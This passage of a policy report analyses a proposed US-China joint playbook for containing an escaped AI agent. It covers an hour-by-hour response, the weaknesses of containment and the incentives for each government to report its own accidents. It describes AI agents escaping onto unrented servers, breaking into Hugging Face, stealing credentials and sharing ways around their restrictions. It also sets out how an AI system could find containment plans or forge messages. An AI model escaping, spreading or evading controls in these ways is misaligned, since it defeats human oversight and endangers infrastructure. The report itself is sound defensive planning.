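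Only a few steps benefit from joint approval. The two governments could agree on the text of a warning to operators, what happens to captured copies of a model, and when the emergency is over. A separate rule should always require the other government's consent for actions that reach into its country, such as examining its servers or taking evidence abroad.

Existing international bodies could also act in parallel, since, as Chatham House points out, they can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to reach a new consensus. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. If an escaped agent disrupted stock markets, regulators could start work while diplomats were still exchanging messages.

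### The first 72 hours of an escape

In this hypothetical case, an American developer discovers that an agent from an internal test is running on servers that nobody at the company rented. Some of the servers belong to an American cloud company and others to a Chinese one. Some copies of the agent depend on the developer's systems to run the model, while others have their own copies of the model weights. The two governments have adopted a playbook, and their incident channel is open.

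Hour 0 is when someone discovers the escape, which may be long after it happened, as it was in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

| Hour | Who acts | What the other side learns | Consent needed | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer ends the test, cuts the agent off from its systems and asks the American cloud company to isolate the servers | Nothing yet | None | The whole response |
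| 2 | The cloud company isolates the servers, saves their records and finds traffic to a Chinese cloud company; the developer calls CAISI, the government's AI testing centre | Nothing yet | None | The decision to declare an incident |
| 4 | The State Department declares an incident and notifies Beijing | An American model is running without authorisation; suspected Chinese addresses; time of the next update | The developer's, given in advance | Full logs and details of the model |
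| 5 | A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and alerts the Cyberspace Administration and CNCERT | Someone has read the message | None | China's severity rating |
| 8 | The Chinese cloud company isolates the listed servers | Number of servers isolated; whether any copy is still running | None from Washington | Chinese customers' data |
| 12 | Cybersecurity agencies in both countries warn cloud companies and data centres | The text of the warning | Both governments', for a shared text; after an hour, each may send its own | The choice of recipients |
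| 24 | Specialists from both countries compare their findings on a call | New addresses and known harm | Washington's and the developer's, to examine captured weights; Beijing's, to send server records abroad | Criminal investigations |
| 30 | A Chinese data centre finds another group of servers and isolates it, interrupting a delivery company's service | Time of isolation and any effects abroad | None from Washington | The decision to interrupt the service |
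| 48 | Companies in both countries replace stolen passwords and repair affected systems | Progress and a list of saved evidence | Both governments', before anyone destroys a captured copy | Work on the machines |
| 72 | Officials check whether they can end the emergency | Results of the latest searches | Both governments' | Any extra precautions |

The developer's call at hour 2 is the weakest point on the American side. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models. The playbook would therefore need agreements signed in advance with the main developers that set a deadline for the call and let the government pass basic facts to Beijing.

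By hour 4, cutting the agent off from the developer's systems has stopped the copies that relied on them. The copies with their own weights are still running in China, where the developer cannot stop them. Washington does not yet know whether they have caused harm, but it should send the notification anyway. The addresses let the Chinese company act, and admitting that the agent is American makes a mistaken accusation less likely. If the agent had already entered a Chinese power grid, Washington should make an emergency call before sending the written notification.

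The Chinese officer's acknowledgement at hour 5 doesn't commit Beijing to anything, so the officer should not need permission to send it. Beijing doesn't need Washington's approval to isolate servers in China. The playbook should ask the cloud company to keep the isolated machines intact, since wiping them immediately could destroy evidence of where else the agent had gone.

Investigators on both sides would probably want AI tools to read the server records. During the July break-in, Hugging Face found that restrictions on leading American models hindered its defence. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to AsiaOne. A playbook could name in advance which models defenders may use and who can lift the restrictions, so that victims don't have to look for a usable model during an attack. Covino and colleagues also recommend a common format for alerts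 about AI agents, which would make the shared warning at hour 12 quicker to write.

The call at hour 24 raises the most difficult question of consent. A Chinese company now has a copy of an American frontier model on its machines, and the developer wants it destroyed. Chinese investigators have a legitimate reason to learn what the agent did in their networks, but the same machines contain weights that a Chinese competitor would want. A reasonable compromise would let the investigators read the records of the agent's activity while the weights stay sealed, and then have both sides confirm the copy's destruction. American officials could watch the deletion by video, but they could not be certain that nobody had made another copy first.

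If a warning centre existed, one of its third-country experts could examine the sealed machines at the cloud company's premises and report whether the agent was still active, so no American official would need access to a Chinese data centre.

At hour 30, the Chinese data centre has to choose between keeping a delivery company's service running and ending the incident faster. If the centre isolates only the affected servers, the response remains in Gruetzemacher's Class 0. Shutting down a whole region of the cloud company's network would be Class 1 and could also interrupt service for foreign customers. In that case, the playbook should require advance notice where time allows, but leave the decision to Beijing.

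The emergency is still open at hour 72. Officials isolated the last known copy at hour 30, so only 42 quiet hours have passed, and the illustrative rule requires 48. The governments can stand down at hour 78 at the earliest, if nobody finds another copy. If either government has doubts, both should keep searching, though each may gradually restore services on its own territory.

If the developer were Chinese, the two governments would swap roles. The Cyberspace Administration would probably find it easier to order the developer to stop, while Washington might have to ask an American cloud company to suspend the rented accounts. The company could do so at once if its customer contracts forbade such use. Beijing's first message might be slower, since Chinese officials have often waited for instructions from their leaders before speaking to Washington in a crisis.

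After the emergency, each government would first write its own timeline for the review. Specialists would then compare the two and look for delays, such as an hour lost because nobody knew which office to call. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviews without blame because people close to an incident are more likely to be honest if they do not expect punishment. The two governments could base their next exercise on the corrected timeline, with the Chinese side playing the country where the model escaped.

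## Where does a joint playbook stop working?

A joint playbook works best when an escaped AI system runs on a few known machines and spreads slowly, and its developer can identify it. The playbook loses most of its value when the system spreads faster than officials can act, when nobody recognises the incident, or when no one can reach the copies. Even then, a quick message may keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

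The two governments have no joint playbook to test, so the evidence comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, studies of extreme responses, and role-playing exercises.

### Speed

Suppose the number of servers an escaped agent runs on doubles every six hours, a rate assumed for illustration. After *t* hours, the number has grown by a factor of 2^(t/6), so it increases by about 12% in one hour and 256-fold in 48 hours. The delays below are all deadlines or waiting times that apply, or have applied, to people.

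| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | China's reporting deadline for operators of critical infrastructure | 1.12-fold |
| 4 hours | First message to Beijing in the 72-hour scenario | 1.6-fold |
| 12 hours | Shortest reported wait for a Chinese answer after the 2001 aircraft collision | 4-fold |
| 24 hours | Agreed reply time for crisis calls on the Defense Telephone Link | 16-fold |
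| 48 hours | Notice for an ordinary call on the same link | 256-fold |
| 72 hours | New York's reporting deadline for AI developers | 4,096-fold |

Growth cannot continue like this for long, because every copy needs computing capacity. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and 60 doublings in that time would turn one server into more than a billion billion. An agent that started on ten servers and could get into only a thousand would reach its limit after about 40 hours. After that, it would stop spreading, but further delay would still allow more harm.

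Slowing the agent's growth helps more than deleting copies afterward. If automatic limits on new cloud accounts stretched the doubling time from 6 hours to 12, the agent would grow 16-fold in 48 hours instead of 256-fold. Without those limits, the agent would recover from the deletion of 90% of its copies in about 20 hours.

A faster line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The September 2026 agreement does little to speed up communication after someone notices an incident, because neither government's passage on the channel, as ChinaTechNews prints it, sets a deadline for answering a message.

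One remedy is to automate some responses. Gruetzemacher expects some losses of control to happen faster than people can make decisions, which is one reason to install automatic circuit-breakers. But Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, because a false alarm would do so much damage. Automation therefore speeds up the smaller measures, but politicians still have to decide on the largest ones.

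Another remedy is to warn earlier. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that governments must escalate an incident while help from abroad can still contain it, so they have to send the first message before anyone is sure of the facts. Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network among existing national AI safety institutes, which would avoid the long wait for a new treaty. Specialists who already knew each other could compare findings while officials were still briefing their ministers. But China has no institute in the current network, so Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on a Chinese counterpart.

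### Accidents that look like attacks

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the local police before either it or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Both companies had strong reasons to cooperate, and neither could respond with military force. A Chinese power company in Hugging Face's position would report the break-in to a government that might well suspect American intelligence first.

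RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, warns that precautions can add to a crisis. A government that does not yet understand a warning may raise its forces' readiness, add surveillance or consult its allies. Each step is prudent, but the other side may see it as preparation for an attack and respond in kind. The commentary is about AI in military warning systems, but an unexplained intrusion into a power grid would put leaders under the same pressure.

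RSIS suggests four questions to ask before acting on a warning: whether others can see the response, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off later options. Isolating a rented server raises few of these concerns, while sending warships towards Taiwan raises all of them. A playbook could sort its steps by these questions and let duty officers take the less visible, reversible ones before anyone knows who is responsible.

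A notice could also be a lie. A government that had launched a cyberattack might report an escaped model to delay retaliation. The more often attackers would do this, the weaker a notice is as evidence of an accident. Suppose that an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, that governments send notices after 80% of accidents, and that attackers send false ones 20% of the time. A notice then raises the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to 80%. If attackers also sent false notices 80% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%.

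The two governments can discourage false notices by requiring facts that the recipient can use, above all the addresses of the affected servers. An attacker who supplied a full and accurate list would give up the attack. An attacker could still sacrifice some servers and hide the others, so the playbook should state plainly that a notice does not oblige the recipient to stop defending itself or looking for more servers.

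Even an honest notice may lead to a dispute over whether the event was an accident. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to descriptions of the July break-in as a loss of human control. Khlaaf attributed it to faulty reward functions in a task that the models had been "directed and given access to do". Beijing could raise a similar objection if an American company turned off a model's safeguards, told it to attack software and then called the result an accident. A notice would be easier to accept if it reported what the company had authorised and what the system did, without yet labelling the event.

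### Unrecognised and unforeseen incidents

A misaligned system may give no clear sign that anything is wrong, so nobody declares an incident and the playbook goes unused. The governments can partly compensate by triggering the plan in response to visible effects, such as a break-in or a group of servers that nobody admits to renting. These triggers miss a system that has not yet caused any effects, and they produce false alarms.

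Staff may also notice a problem but mistake it for a familiar one. When its agents overloaded a server in early July 2026, OpenAI treated the failure as an ordinary outage and rebuilt the server. That would have been a sensible response to an ordinary outage, but it restored the agents' message board and internet access three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

A joint playbook would have the same weakness on a larger scale, because its writers can list only the cases they have thought of. Stix and colleagues add that even if misalignment were solved, advanced systems might still malfunction unexpectedly for other reasons, and nobody can rule this out beforehand.

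Gruetzemacher offers a way to plan for AI systems whose behaviour nobody has foreseen. Any such system needs hardware to run on, and to operate globally without people it would depend on five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. A plan built around these would name the people who can disconnect each one and would not need to predict how the incident began. But it assumes that the authorities can reach whatever the system is using, and Gruetzemacher warns that a capable system might have spread to consumer devices instead.

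The joint playbook should probably be short. Contact lists, powers to isolate machines and rules for consent would be useful in almost any incident. Detailed instructions for twenty imagined incidents would take longer to negotiate and might mislead responders during an incident that nobody had imagined.

### Exposure and forged messages

Many people would need to know what the playbook said, including staff at AI developers and cloud companies that use AI systems every day. A system might therefore find the plan in a company's files and learn which accounts its operators would close first. None of the companies' accounts of the 2026 break-ins describes this, but the credentials that OpenAI's agents obtained at Hugging Face included some for its internal messaging system, where defenders could be discussing their response.

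The two governments could publish the outline of the plan and keep the working details on paper or on machines with no outside connection. However, people cannot rehearse a plan they have not read. Secrecy may also weaken deterrence. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures could deter an AI system that was considering whether to resist human control. For this to work, the system would have to know that the measures existed. The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead and weigh their chances, and nobody can test it safely.

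An escaped system, or a third country that wanted to cause trouble, might attack the channel as well as the plan. It could forge a message or cut the line. A forged alarm could lead a government to disconnect healthy services. A forged all-clear would be more dangerous, because both sides might reopen their networks while the system was still running.

The checks on a message should therefore depend on the action it would trigger. An officer can isolate a few servers after an unconfirmed alarm and reconnect them later, but should confirm an all-clear by a second route before acting on it. At the assumed growth rate, an hour of checking allows about 12% more spread, which is a small harm compared with returning to normal too early.

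The two governments need a backup way to communicate in place before a crisis. Smith and colleagues report that players in one of RAND's exercises asked for secure communications because a widespread rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, leaving ordinary calls and emails unreliable. The United States needed a backup line to Moscow on 11 September 2001, and had one in its nuclear message centre. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or its escalation. The two governments also have embassies in each other's capitals, so an official could deliver a paper message by hand, which is slow but would be hard for an AI system to fake.

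### Copies that nobody can recall

Most playbook steps assume that somebody can turn the system off. In the 72-hour scenario, the developer first cuts the escaped agent off from the company's own systems. That step is not available for an open-weight model, and removing the weights from the developer's website prevents only some new downloads. Somani and colleagues note that these models are also harder to monitor, because people can use and modify them with little oversight. Stolen weights pose the same problem once the thief has shared them.

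A playbook can still reduce the harm. Cloud companies can close accounts running a dangerous copy, and software makers can fix the flaws it exploits. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits the number of places to look. None of this helps much against a smaller model running on private computers, and neither Washington nor Beijing could keep a promise to "end access" to such a model.

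The most important decision comes before release, when the developer can still test the model and withhold it. This decision is complicated because defenders also benefit from open weights, as Hugging Face did in July.

Recovery may also be incomplete when the weights were never public. If responders cannot be sure they have found every copy, Gruetzemacher sees leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely as the one near-certain way to keep a system contained. Replacing the affected networks and computers would give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept either course unless the damage was already enormous.

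Beyond that lie measures of last resort. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, studied three that the United States might try alone against a globally distributed system:

- **Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and nobody knows how many computers inside buildings would survive.
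- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow a rogue AI and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the network has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete.
- **Specialised AI tools.** Programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Such tools are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing that spread matters most. The study also contains the best argument for keeping a channel open in the worst case. Without communication and a credible signal of intent, other countries would mistake nuclear explosions meant to stop the AI for a first strike, and might retaliate with their own weapons. A message might prevent that retaliation, even though it would not make the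 explosions effective against the AI.

### Shutdowns that hurt both countries

Cloud services, payment systems and suppliers serve customers across borders, so a shutdown in one country also harms the other. Even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages, according to Gruetzemacher, and a general shutdown of power and production could affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care.

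The costs and benefits may also fall on different countries. Suppose closing part of a Chinese cloud network would cost Chinese companies $100 million and American customers $20 million. The closure would prevent $80 million of harm in China and $120 million in the United States.

| | Harm prevented | Cost of closure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $80 million | $100 million | –$20 million |
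| United States | $120 million | $20 million | +$100 million |
| Together | $200 million | $120 million | +$80 million |

The closure would benefit the two countries taken together, but Beijing would lose by ordering it. Any American payment between $20 million and $100 million would leave both better off, but Congress would probably be reluctant to approve one. Reciprocity is a more realistic basis for cooperation, since the next escaped model might be on American servers and threaten China. That works only if both governments expect the arrangement to last and believe they are about equally exposed.

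It would be better to need fewer large shutdowns. Players in RAND's exercises wanted to disconnect only the riskiest machines, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could coordinate the effort. They thought the U.S. government was poorly equipped to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls, and noted that many are made by foreign companies. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into these products. Players also raised understandable concerns about civil rights and security. A switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city, for example, would attract attackers.

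### False assurance

A written plan may make governments and companies feel safer than they are. A report by The Future Society (2026) on a 2025 meeting about AI incidents includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". The United States and China don't even have a written joint plan, but if they signed one, officials could easily announce it at a summit and present the problem as solved. An agreement to delay a profitable model, by contrast, would provoke opposition.

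The plan might do harm if developers relied on it and took more risks. Suppose it reduced the average damage from an incident by 30%, but the added risk-taking led to 50% more incidents. Total damage would rise by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The plan would break even if incidents increased by about 43%. No study shows that response plans for AI have made developers more careless, so this is a reason for caution, not a prediction.

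Preparation can also focus on the wrong problem. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the public and Washington to turn against them. Planning for a political backlash does not prepare a company to disconnect a server, though the companies may well be rehearsing containment too.

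Researchers who write about emergency response, such as Stix and colleagues, usually treat it as an addition to prevention. A joint playbook could therefore list the incidents it cannot handle and the preventive measure each one requires. For open-weight models, that measure would be testing before release. Regular exercises would also help, provided the organisers reported failures and did not design the scenarios to make the plan succeed.

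### What crisis exercises have found

RAND's "Day After AGI" series is the closest thing to a rehearsal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Each exercise puts 10 to 16 people in a two-hour meeting about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The series includes "Robot Insurgency," the exercise in which players faced a cyberattack of unknown origin. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025.

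The four groups had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while each of the other three included one to three.

The cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Before they knew the source, the players looked for steps that would make sense whatever it was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

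By the second turn, the AI agents behind the attack had begun to take over factories. In all four runs, the players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer later found so dangerous. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

The players' preferred responses conflicted most over how to treat China. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was the cause, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Mobilising against China in the first week could destroy the cooperation they would need in the second week if a rogue AI turned out to be responsible.

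In all four runs, players called international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI. They also said a back channel to Beijing would help if it were set up beforehand, so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. Godek and Elmgren likewise recommend building communications before a crisis. But the players also worried that China or other states would exploit the emergency, and they asked for ways to deter them. A playbook would have to keep deterrence from undermining cooperation, perhaps by having Washington use the channel to explain any military precautions as it takes them.

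Other exercises have covered related subjects. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it organised in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister.

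Role-play is good at revealing what people do not know. The players in "Robot Insurgency" soon discovered that they had no list of machines to disconnect, no quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner and no agreed message for the public. Role-play can also reveal conflicting choices, such as the options on China. RAND's Girven calls the exercises a way to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is "still largely speculative".

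A joint playbook cannot show how likely a crisis is, and neither can a crisis exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that every scenario in its series is an acute crisis by design. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes news coverage of the AI companies' rehearsals for treating the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, and argues that cybersecurity debates have followed the same pattern for thirty years.

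The four runs also provide little evidence about whether a joint playbook would work. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the players' wish for a back channel does not show that anyone in Beijing would answer it. The organisers told the players that AI agents were definitely responsible, although real investigators might still disagree about this after a week. The players also had no playbook to follow, though Smith and colleagues say that future exercises might give participants a ready-made one to criticise. Running the exercise as a Track II dialogue, with Chinese experts playing Beijing, would test a joint plan much better.

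### What a playbook can still do

A playbook takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so in the table below, "prevent" means stopping further harm, "slow" means gaining time, and "inform" means helping the other government understand what is happening.

| Incident | What a playbook can still do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent depends on its developer's systems | Prevent | The developer can cut it off |
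| A copy with its own weights runs on a few known servers | Prevent, if people act early | Hosting companies can isolate the servers |
| An agent spreads faster than officials can respond | Slow | Automatic limits can act before anyone holds a meeting |
| People or agents run a dangerous open-weight model on many private machines | Slow | Nobody can recall the copies, but companies can close accounts and repair flaws |
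| A state presents an attack as an accident | Slow | Defenders can isolate the machines whether or not the notice is true |
| An intrusion has no known source | Inform | Each government can say what it knows before the other retaliates |
| The harm is over before anyone notices | Inform | A late explanation may still prevent a wrong accusation |
| A system disrupts normal communications | Inform, if a backup route works | Messages need a path that the system does not control |
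| Officials believe a false report from an AI adviser | Nothing in time | They do not know that there is an incident |
| A misaligned system gives no sign of trouble | Nothing | Nobody puts the plan into effect |
| People lose control with no possibility of recovery | Nothing | Only earlier prevention could have helped |

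## Would either government report its own accident?

Either government would probably report an accident if it needed the other's help to contain it or if the other was about to discover it anyway. It would have much less reason to report one it could hide. The September 2026 agreement creates no duty to report, and no public record shows either government warning the other about an escaped model. The answer therefore depends on what each would expect to gain or lose by reporting.

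### A simple model of the choice

A government gains by reporting when

*r* × *L* > *C*

Here *r* is how much the other side's help lowers the chance of a disaster, *L* is the loss the reporting country itself would suffer in that disaster, and *C* is the harm it would suffer from disclosure. Suppose, for illustration, that help lowers the chance by five percentage points (*r* = 0.05) and the country would lose 100 units in the disaster (*L* = 100). Reporting then reduces its expected loss by 5 units, so the government reports if the harm from disclosure is 3 units and conceals the accident if it is 8.

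The other side can help simply by not mistaking the accident for an attack. *L* then includes the conflict that a report may prevent.

But *L* leaves out the other country's losses. If an escaped American model threatened 100 units of damage in China and only 20 in the United States, a report would be worth 1 unit to Washington (0.05 × 20). Washington would conceal the accident even if disclosure did the United States only 3 units of harm, although this is the kind of accident Beijing would most want to hear about. Fear of retaliation and the hope of getting warnings in return would give Washington further reasons to report.

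The inequality also treats a government as a single person. In practice, the officials who decide whether to report bear much of *C* themselves, perhaps through a lost job or a hostile hearing, while the whole country bears *L*. *C* is also the easiest of the three terms to imagine in the first hours, when an official can picture the headlines but may have no idea whether the other side could help. For both reasons, governments would probably conceal accidents more often than the inequality suggests.

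### What disclosure would cost

Much of *C* comes from disputes that the two governments already have. The table lists the main costs that each might expect.

| Cost | Reporting an American accident | Reporting a Chinese accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lost secrets | Abilities of an unreleased model and the software flaws it used | The same, plus clues about the chips behind the model |
| Blame | Support for the complaint that Washington does not police its own companies | Doubt about Beijing's claim to keep AI under control |
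| Export controls | Little direct effect | An argument for tighter American controls on chips |
| Model copying | Details that might help a rival copy the model | Possible evidence that the developer copied an American model |
| Pressure on companies | Investigations, lawsuits and calls for regulation | Limits on open-weight releases and the loss of foreign customers |

Beijing has reason to worry that admitting an accident would lead to tighter export controls. In July, Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, noted that Beijing was discussing whether to regulate its most advanced models because of their capabilities. Burnham concluded that the United States and its allies should tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. An admitted accident would support that argument better than a discussion of regulation does. Washington was still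 changing its controls in November, when it tightened limits on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, as BigGo Finance reported.

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, could also discourage disclosure. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and said the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness", in a passage that K-LOVE carried. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as unfounded. If a model from one of these companies escaped, American investigators would want its records to contain it, but they could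 also search them for signs of distillation. A Chinese official would therefore have good reason to withhold the records.

Washington would worry more about blame, because the best-known accidents so far are American. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), by Imran Khalid, describes how OpenAI's agents posted roughly 18,000 messages on a defunct German wiki in the spring of 2026, sharing ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 agents then took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Khalid points out that neither case involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. Chinese state media have already used this kind of material. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV attacked Anthropic and asked why Washington did not investigate its own companies first, in the same post that set out conditions for the September talks.

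American officials also talk publicly about Chinese accidents. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an Axios programme about an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent thought the incident had helped Beijing see how powerful its own models were. That may be true, but a Chinese official deciding whether to report the next accident would remember that Bessent had discussed this one publicly.

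*C* is probably higher for Beijing, because its companies could lose chips as well as prestige if it admitted an accident. Washington has less to lose from each report, but it has more accidents to report, judging by the public record.

### Changing the balance

The design of the channel can change these terms. The table starts from the case in which disclosure costs 8 and the government conceals.

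| Change | Value of reporting | Cost of disclosure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 8 | Conceal |
| The recipient promises confidentiality | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 4 | Report |
| Confidentiality is so strict that cloud companies get no warning | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 4 | Conceal |
| The two sides exchange routine messages | 0.07 × 100 = 7 | 6 | Report |
| Neutral staff receive the report first | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 3 | Report |
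| The other side has a 30% chance of discovering a cover-up | 5 + 0.3 × 12 = 8.6 | 8 | Report |

Confidentiality reduces the public blame a government faces for reporting, but it does much less to protect secrets, since the rival government still reads the message. It can also reduce *r*, because the recipient has to tell cloud companies and network operators which servers to isolate. A sensible rule would let the recipient pass on the servers' addresses but not the developer's name.

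Routine messages affect both sides of the inequality. A duty officer who handles them every week will probably respond faster to a serious one, which raises *r*. A report also attracts less attention when it is one of many, which lowers *C*. The effect on *C* would be smaller if all the routine messages were trivial, because a report of a real escape would still stand out.

If neutral staff received the report first, they could check it and forward only what the other government needed. This would protect the sender's secrets but take time, so *r* falls a little in the example. The sender would also have to trust the neutral staff to keep the rest secret.

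The last row adds a probability *q* that the other side discovers a concealed accident, in which case the government that hid it loses *F*. The government now gains by reporting when *rL* + *qF* > *C*. With *F* = 12, it should report once *q* exceeds 25%. *F* would include anger over both the accident and the lie, and the loss of future warnings from the other side.

The companies' disclosures in the summer of 2026 give this reasoning some support. OpenAI came forward when the Hugging Face break-in was already public, so silence would have been risky. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so the risk of discovery cannot have been its only motive. But Anthropic's admission was less embarrassing because OpenAI had gone first.

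None of these changes affects *L*, but better information can change a government's estimate of it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks Washington could influence Beijing if it would "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it". Beijing has changed its estimate before. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected claims about Anthropic's Mythos model were hype or an excuse to deny China access. They later worried that such systems could expose Chinese telecoms and logistics networks to attack, which Lee believes gave them a real incentive to support crisis communication.

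### Accidents that governments do not hear about

A government cannot report what its companies have not told it, and domestic reporting is weak in both countries, as Elmgren and Koh concede. Suppose a government hears in time about half of all serious accidents and is willing to report 60% of those. The other government then learns of only 30%. If companies told their government about 80% of accidents, that figure would rise to 48%. If the government still heard about only half but reported all of them, it would rise to 50%. Better domestic rules could help about as much as better relations between the two governments, and each government can adopt them alone.

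A company faces its own version of the inequality, and it has a stronger reason to stay silent because it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a national disaster but much of the harm from disclosure. OpenAI already faces state investigations over the Hugging Face break-in. Brookings noted that the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the market. Those controls did not follow a reported accident, but they showed how quickly concern about a model can stop its sales.

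Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that competing private companies, not the government, drive American AI development. The current administration largely accepts this. Bessent told Axios that government reviews of models were voluntary, that people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility, and that the administration could intervene if a laboratory ignored safety concerns. In practice, the company would usually be the first to decide whether to tell Washington about an accident.

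Beijing has more power over its companies but may know less about their models' most dangerous abilities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese laboratories' testing for extreme risks was "nowhere near" the American level. The laboratories must comply with so many government rules that they do little voluntary testing. Shanghai AI Lab is one exception. It has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026).

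If an American model broke into Chinese servers and Washington said nothing for a week, Beijing could not tell whether U.S. officials were hiding the accident or had not heard about it. A late report should therefore state when the company discovered the problem and when the government learned of it. If a government expected the same punishment for a late report as for a cover-up, it might decide not to report at all.

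### Is self-interest enough?

The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks require only that both governments understand how severe the risk is. It describes Beijing's likely motive as "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation". In the terms used above, it is arguing that *L* is so large that mutual trust hardly matters.

This is more persuasive as a reason to receive warnings than as a reason to send them. If Beijing expects a runaway model to come from an American laboratory, as the Center for American Progress believes, it will want the United States to promise to report but see less need to make the same promise itself. Self-interest will lead both governments to report only if each thinks that withholding its own warnings would mean losing the other's.

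Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose a more modest arrangement in which technical experts would regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side giving anything up in return. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safeguard because it considers the safeguard useful. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each country decided independently to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only how and when to announce their decisions.

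Such an exchange would keep *C* low because nobody would have to admit to an accident. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that the two sides might also agree to contact each other about urgent developments between meetings, but thought a full crisis mechanism was too much to expect in the next phase. Two months later, the governments promised an incident channel, so this forecast was slightly too cautious, though it may still prove right if they don't follow through.

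Chinese analysts put more weight on fairness. Cai Cuihong wants any exchange of incident reports to be mutual and limited to high-risk problems, according to aisafetychina. Cai warns that AI security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. A social media account linked to CCTV has also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold China back, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Cai's two conditions make sense under the inequality, because reciprocity raises the value of sending a report and a narrow scope limits what the sender can lose. But even with reciprocity, each side could wait for the other to admit an accident first.

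### The case for doubting Beijing

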